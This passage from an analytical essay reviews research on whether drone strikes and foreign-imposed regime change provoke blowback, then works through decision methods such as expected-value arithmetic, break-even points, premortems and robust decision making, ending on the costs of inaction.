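Mahmood and Jetter (2019), in *Military Intervention via Drone Strikes*, point out that such comparisons can mislead because a strike may coincide with a lull it didn't cause. Militants who are reorganizing hold more meetings, which makes them easier to hit, and they also launch fewer attacks. Mahmood and Jetter tried to avoid this problem by comparing windy days with calm ones. Drones fly badly in strong gusts, so wind prevents some strikes regardless of the militants' plans. The comparison works like an experiment if wind affects terrorism only by preventing strikes.

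The estimate comes from dividing one small difference by another. The data cover 420 strikes from 2006 to 2016. When gusts were 10 kilometres an hour stronger, there were about 0.02 fewer strikes that day, and the results imply about 0.09 fewer terrorist attacks a day across Pakistan over the following week. Dividing the second number by the first gives roughly 4.4 extra attacks a day for each strike. An ordinary comparison using the same data showed no effect.

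The estimate is too large to take literally. An extra 4.4 attacks a day for a week makes 31 attacks per strike, or almost 13,000 for all 420 strikes, but Pakistan had only 11,461 terrorist attacks in the whole period. Mahmood and Jetter calculate that strikes caused 2,964 deaths and 16 percent of the attacks, but they count only one day of extra attacks for each strike. The published version, *Gone with the wind* (2023), puts the share of attacks at up to 19 percent, and a summary of the research, *Killing to Multiply?*, puts it at 10.7 to 12.5 percent.

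In *Comment on "Gone with the Wind"*, Haddad, Hennicke and colleagues (2023) reproduced the published results and tested them in four ways. The results held in three tests, but not when the researchers compared days only with others in the same year. Within a year, windy days didn't reliably have fewer strikes, and in 2013 and 2014 they sometimes had more. A standard measure of how well the wind predicts strikes, which should be at least 10, fell from 19.4 to 1.1.

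The original finding therefore depended on calmer years having more strikes. Much else changed from year to year, including the strength of the militant groups, and the study could adjust for only some of these changes. The finding is therefore weak evidence that drone strikes caused terrorism.

*The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan* also used the weather, in this case cloud and rain, along with the closure of a drone base, to estimate the effects of drone strikes. It found that each strike from mid-2008 to 2016 caused at least one suicide bombing within a month. Mahmood and Jetter studied most of the same strikes but found no significant rise in suicide attacks for up to two months afterwards.

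According to Political Science Now's *Drone Strikes Targeting Terrorist Leaders Could Increase Terrorism*, Anouk Rigterink's *The Wane of Command* (2021) examines 137 strikes aimed at individual leaders and compares those that killed their target with those that missed. Whether a missile hits is largely a matter of luck, so the groups whose leaders died should otherwise resemble the groups whose leaders survived. After a hit, groups carried out 48 to 70 percent more attacks in three of the next six months, and the differences in the other three months could have been chance. Rigterink attributes the increase to new leaders struggling to control their followers.

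Johnston and Sarbahi had found fewer attacks in weeks when a strike killed a leader. Both results could be right, since a group might be in disarray for a week and then more violent for months. Rigterink compared strikes that hit with strikes that missed, which also leaves open whether a government should strike at all.

All of these comparisons could miss the effect of living under constant threat. *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence* (Mir and Moore, 2019) found that militants who feared strikes moved less, communicated less and trusted one another less, and that violence fell by more than the damage from the strikes could explain. If fear reduces attacks every week, comparing weeks with and without strikes will understate the benefit.

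### Asking people who lived under the drones

None of those studies measured recruitment, which is central to the argument about blowback. In *Do U.S. Drone Strikes Cause Blowback?*, Shah (2018) relied mainly on interviews with 167 people from North Waziristan, the district with the most strikes, and concluded that strikes have little effect on militant recruitment in Pakistan or elsewhere. In an earlier report based on 147 interviews, 79 percent of respondents supported the strikes, according to the Institute for Policy Studies' *Coming Drone Blowback*.

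Butt accepts that the strikes had real local support and that sectarian, ethnic and local quarrels have drawn most recruits into militant groups. But Shah interviewed displaced people he could reach, not a random sample. In four polls in FATA between 2010 and 2017, 59 to 76 percent of respondents opposed drone strikes. In a national poll in 2014, 66 percent of Pakistanis disapproved of them and 3 percent approved. Disapproving of the strikes is very different from joining a militant group, so these polls don't refute Shah's conclusion about recruitment.

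| Study | What it compares | Outcome and period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and Sarbahi | Weeks with and without strikes | Attacks in the same week | Fewer |
| Mahmood and Jetter | Windy and calm days | Attacks over the next 7 days, and up to 60 | More |
| *The Impact of Drone Warfare on Suicide Bombings in Pakistan* | Good and bad flying conditions | Suicide bombings within a month | More |
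| Rigterink | Strikes that hit and missed a leader | The group's attacks over six months | More in three months |
| Shah | No comparison group; interviews | Recruitment, as respondents saw it | Little effect |

The studies that count attacks cover only violence in and around Pakistan, and none follows a strike for more than about six months. They can help predict whether a strike will disrupt a local group next week, but not whether the campaign will lead to an attack on an American city in fifteen years. The campaign could also reduce the long-term risk, since a group that loses its best planners may never carry out an attack it would otherwise have managed.

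Counting attacks also leaves out other kinds of harm. In March 2012 an American drone strike in Yemen killed 18 al-Qaeda fighters and reportedly no civilians. Mobile phone data show that about one in twenty people nearby left the area within 24 hours, according to the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Hidden Costs of Precision*.

Newer research covers other countries, but the campaigns are changing faster than researchers can study them. *Air Supremacy Is Not Enough* (Baronchelli, Foresta and colleagues, 2025) examined whether strikes deterred terrorist attacks in Somalia and Yemen between 2016 and 2020. In 2025 alone, the United States carried out 126 strikes in Somalia, according to The Soufan Center (2026). Presidents Bush and Obama together ordered 41 there.

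### Overthrowing governments

Alexander Downes's *Catastrophic Success* (2021) covers much larger interventions, in which foreign powers removed about 120 leaders between 1816 and 2011. Downes compared the leaders' countries with similar ones where no foreign power had intervened. Regime change made civil war more likely over roughly the next decade and made the new leader more likely to lose power violently. It didn't generally improve relations with the intervening country. In a 2011 essay, Downes reported that more than 40 percent of the countries whose leaders were removed had a civil war within ten years.

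He offers two explanations. Toppling a government can break up its army and leave armed men without pay or orders. The new leader also has to satisfy both a foreign patron and a domestic public, which often want opposite things.

Foreign powers tend to intervene in countries that are already in trouble, so some of these civil wars would have happened anyway. Downes adjusted for differences he could measure, but no one can measure how close a government was to collapse before the intervention. Researchers also can't compare successful and failed regime changes the way they can compare missiles that hit with missiles that happened to miss, because a failed attempt at regime change usually differs from a successful one in more than luck.

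Lindsey O'Rourke's *Covert Regime Change* (2018) counts 64 covert and six overt American attempts at regime change during the Cold War. About 39 percent of the covert attempts brought the US-backed side to power. The targeted countries were later more likely than others to suffer civil war or mass killing. A president considering a covert coup could therefore start from a base rate of about four in ten and adjust it for the case at hand. No such base rate exists for harm to the United States itself, because scholars seldom agree on which later events a coup caused.

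### A decision in invented units

Even without good estimates, a leader can use arithmetic to see which unknowns matter most. Suppose a successful strike would bring 10 units of benefit and blowback would do 60 units of harm. If *s* is the chance of success and *b* the chance of blowback, the strike is worth 10*s* − 60*b* on average.

If success is worth 10 points and blowback subtracts 60, an adviser who puts the chance of success at 90 percent and of blowback at 5 percent will value the strike at 9 − 3 = +6. If the true chances are 60 and 15 percent, the strike's value is 6 − 9 = −3, and the government would do better not to strike, provided that doing nothing has a value of zero.

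The adviser's 10-point error about blowback accounts for 6 of the 9 units between the two answers, while the 30-point error about success accounts for only 3. With these numbers, one point of error about blowback changes the answer as much as six points of error about success. Friedman's survey supports correcting a 90 percent estimate of success towards 60, but no survey or forecasting record shows how to correct a 5 percent estimate of blowback.

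Inaction can also do harm. If leaving the threat alone has an expected value of −4, the strike is the better choice even at 60 and 15 percent, because its expected value is −3.

The war with Iran showed that the harm from waiting is as hard to estimate as blowback, and overconfidence can distort that estimate just as easily. If the true harm is 2 instead of 4, waiting is better. A leader who asks only "Will they attack us if we wait?" may overestimate the chance of an attack because of the false-positive bias that Friedman found.

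### Finding the break-even point

A leader who can't estimate the chance of blowback can instead work out how high it would have to be to change the decision. At 60 percent success, the strike breaks even when 60*b equals 6, where b is the chance of blowback, so b is 10 percent. If inaction has a value of -4, the break-even chance rises to about 17 percent. Advisers then only have to judge whether the chance of blowback is above or below that threshold.

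John Mueller and Mark Stewart used this method in *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011) to assess the increase in American spending on homeland security after 2001. They calculated that the increase would be worth the money only if it prevented more than four attacks a day on the scale of the one Shahzad attempted. Even without a precise forecast, there is reason to doubt that it prevented that many.

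The method is less useful when plausible estimates of the chance of blowback fall on both sides of the break-even point. That point also depends on the assumed size of the harm. If blowback would do 120 units of harm instead of 60, the break-even chance at 60 percent success falls from 10 to 5 percent, assuming inaction does no harm. For wars, whose death tolls have fat tails, there may be no reliable average to use. The arithmetic is sound, but there seems to be no experiment showing that leaders who use it decide better.

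### Listing rival explanations and imagining failure

Advisers can also write down several accounts of what an adversary might do, and say what each one predicts. Some evidence for this comes from 1980 experiments in which Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people to write down reasons before saying how sure they were of an answer. Writing reasons against the answer improved calibration, while writing reasons in favour made no difference. The evidence for formal methods such as Analysis of Competing Hypotheses is weaker.

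Gary Klein, who studied the fire commanders, devised an exercise called the premortem. Before a group commits to a plan, its members imagine that the plan has failed badly, and each writes down why. This gives people permission to voice private doubts. In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people think of more reasons for an event when they treat it as certain to have happened.

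In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem on students assessing a plan for a flu epidemic. It reduced their confidence in the plan more than ordinary criticism did. As with the calibration course for Canadian analysts, lower confidence doesn't necessarily mean better calibration. A premortem can reveal a danger nobody had mentioned, but not how likely that danger is. Vivid stories of disaster may even make people overestimate that likelihood.

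### Testing a plan in many possible futures

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed robust decision making for problems where experts can't agree on the probabilities. A computer runs each plan through hundreds or thousands of possible futures, and analysts look for the conditions in which the plan fails. They then try to change it so that it works acceptably in most futures, even if it is no longer the best in any of them.

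The table shows a small version, comparing the strike from the earlier example with an invented limited strike that gains 6 if it succeeds and loses 20 if it causes blowback.

| Chance of success | Chance of blowback | Full strike | Limited strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | +6 | +4.4 |
| 90% | 15% | 0 | +2.4 |
| 60% | 5% | +3 | +2.6 |
| 60% | 15% | −3 | +0.6 |
| 60% | 25% | −9 | −1.4 |

Someone certain that the first row is right would choose the full strike, but anyone unsure which row is right has good reason to prefer the limited strike, which is at most 1.6 units worse than the full strike and can be 7.6 units better.

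Water agencies in the American West have used robust decision making to plan for drought. It suits them because they understand how rivers and reservoirs work, even if they can't predict the rain. A model of how a foreign government will react to a bombing is far less reliable, and running it many times doesn't fix that. If every run assumes that Iran can't close a strait without blocking its own tankers, no run will show Iran closing it to others while its own tankers pass. Analysts also have to choose which futures to include, and that choice can reintroduce probability judgements without anyone stating them.

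### Keeping the option to stop

When a government expects to learn more, a step it can undo has an advantage over one it can't. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher proved in 1974 that waiting for information can be worthwhile even for a decision maker who doesn't mind risk.

Suppose the full strike has a 60 percent chance of success, inaction is worth −4, and the chance of blowback is equally likely to be 5 or 25 percent. Striking now is worth −3 on average. The government could instead investigate for a month and, we assume, learn which figure is right. If it is 5 percent, the government strikes, which is worth +3 on average. If it is 25 percent, the government holds back and accepts −4, because striking would be worth −9 on average. The average across the two cases is −0.5, so investigating first is better unless the delay itself does more than 2.5 units of harm.

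Evidence of blowback usually arrives too late to help. A trial strike might show within days whether the missiles work, but it won't show whether the survivors' children will want revenge. A weak response can also mislead, as Iran's response to the 2025 bombing seems to have misled Trump. Gradual steps have military drawbacks as well. When the United States slowly increased its bombing of North Vietnam from 1965, it gave the North time to build up its air defences. Some steps that look small, such as killing a leader, also can't be undone.

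### What caution can cost

In December 1998 American officials thought that Osama bin Laden was spending the night in a building in Kandahar. They decided against firing cruise missiles, according to the 9/11 Commission, because they doubted the intelligence and feared killing civilians and damaging a nearby mosque. Every method described here might have supported that decision. Yet the officials may have given up a chance to prevent the attacks of September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, although the intelligence may have been wrong and al-Qaeda might have carried out the attacks without bin Laden.

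Rwanda is a clearer case of the harm that inaction can allow. In 1994, months after losing 18 soldiers in Somalia, the United States stayed out while extremists killed at least half a million people. The political scientist Alan Kuperman, who is sceptical of such interventions, estimated that even a large force sent once the genocide was evident would have saved only about 125,000. Saving that many people would still have been an enormous benefit, which a government would have overlooked if it considered only the risks of acting.

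Missed opportunities are at least as hard to study as blowback. An attack that follows an intervention leads to inquiries and books, but when a government does not intervene, nobody can name the people it would have saved. Officials may therefore learn to fear mistakes that leave evidence more than those that do not. To guard against this, they can apply the same methods to the decision to wait, for example by holding a premortem in which they imagine that the government held back and disaster followed.
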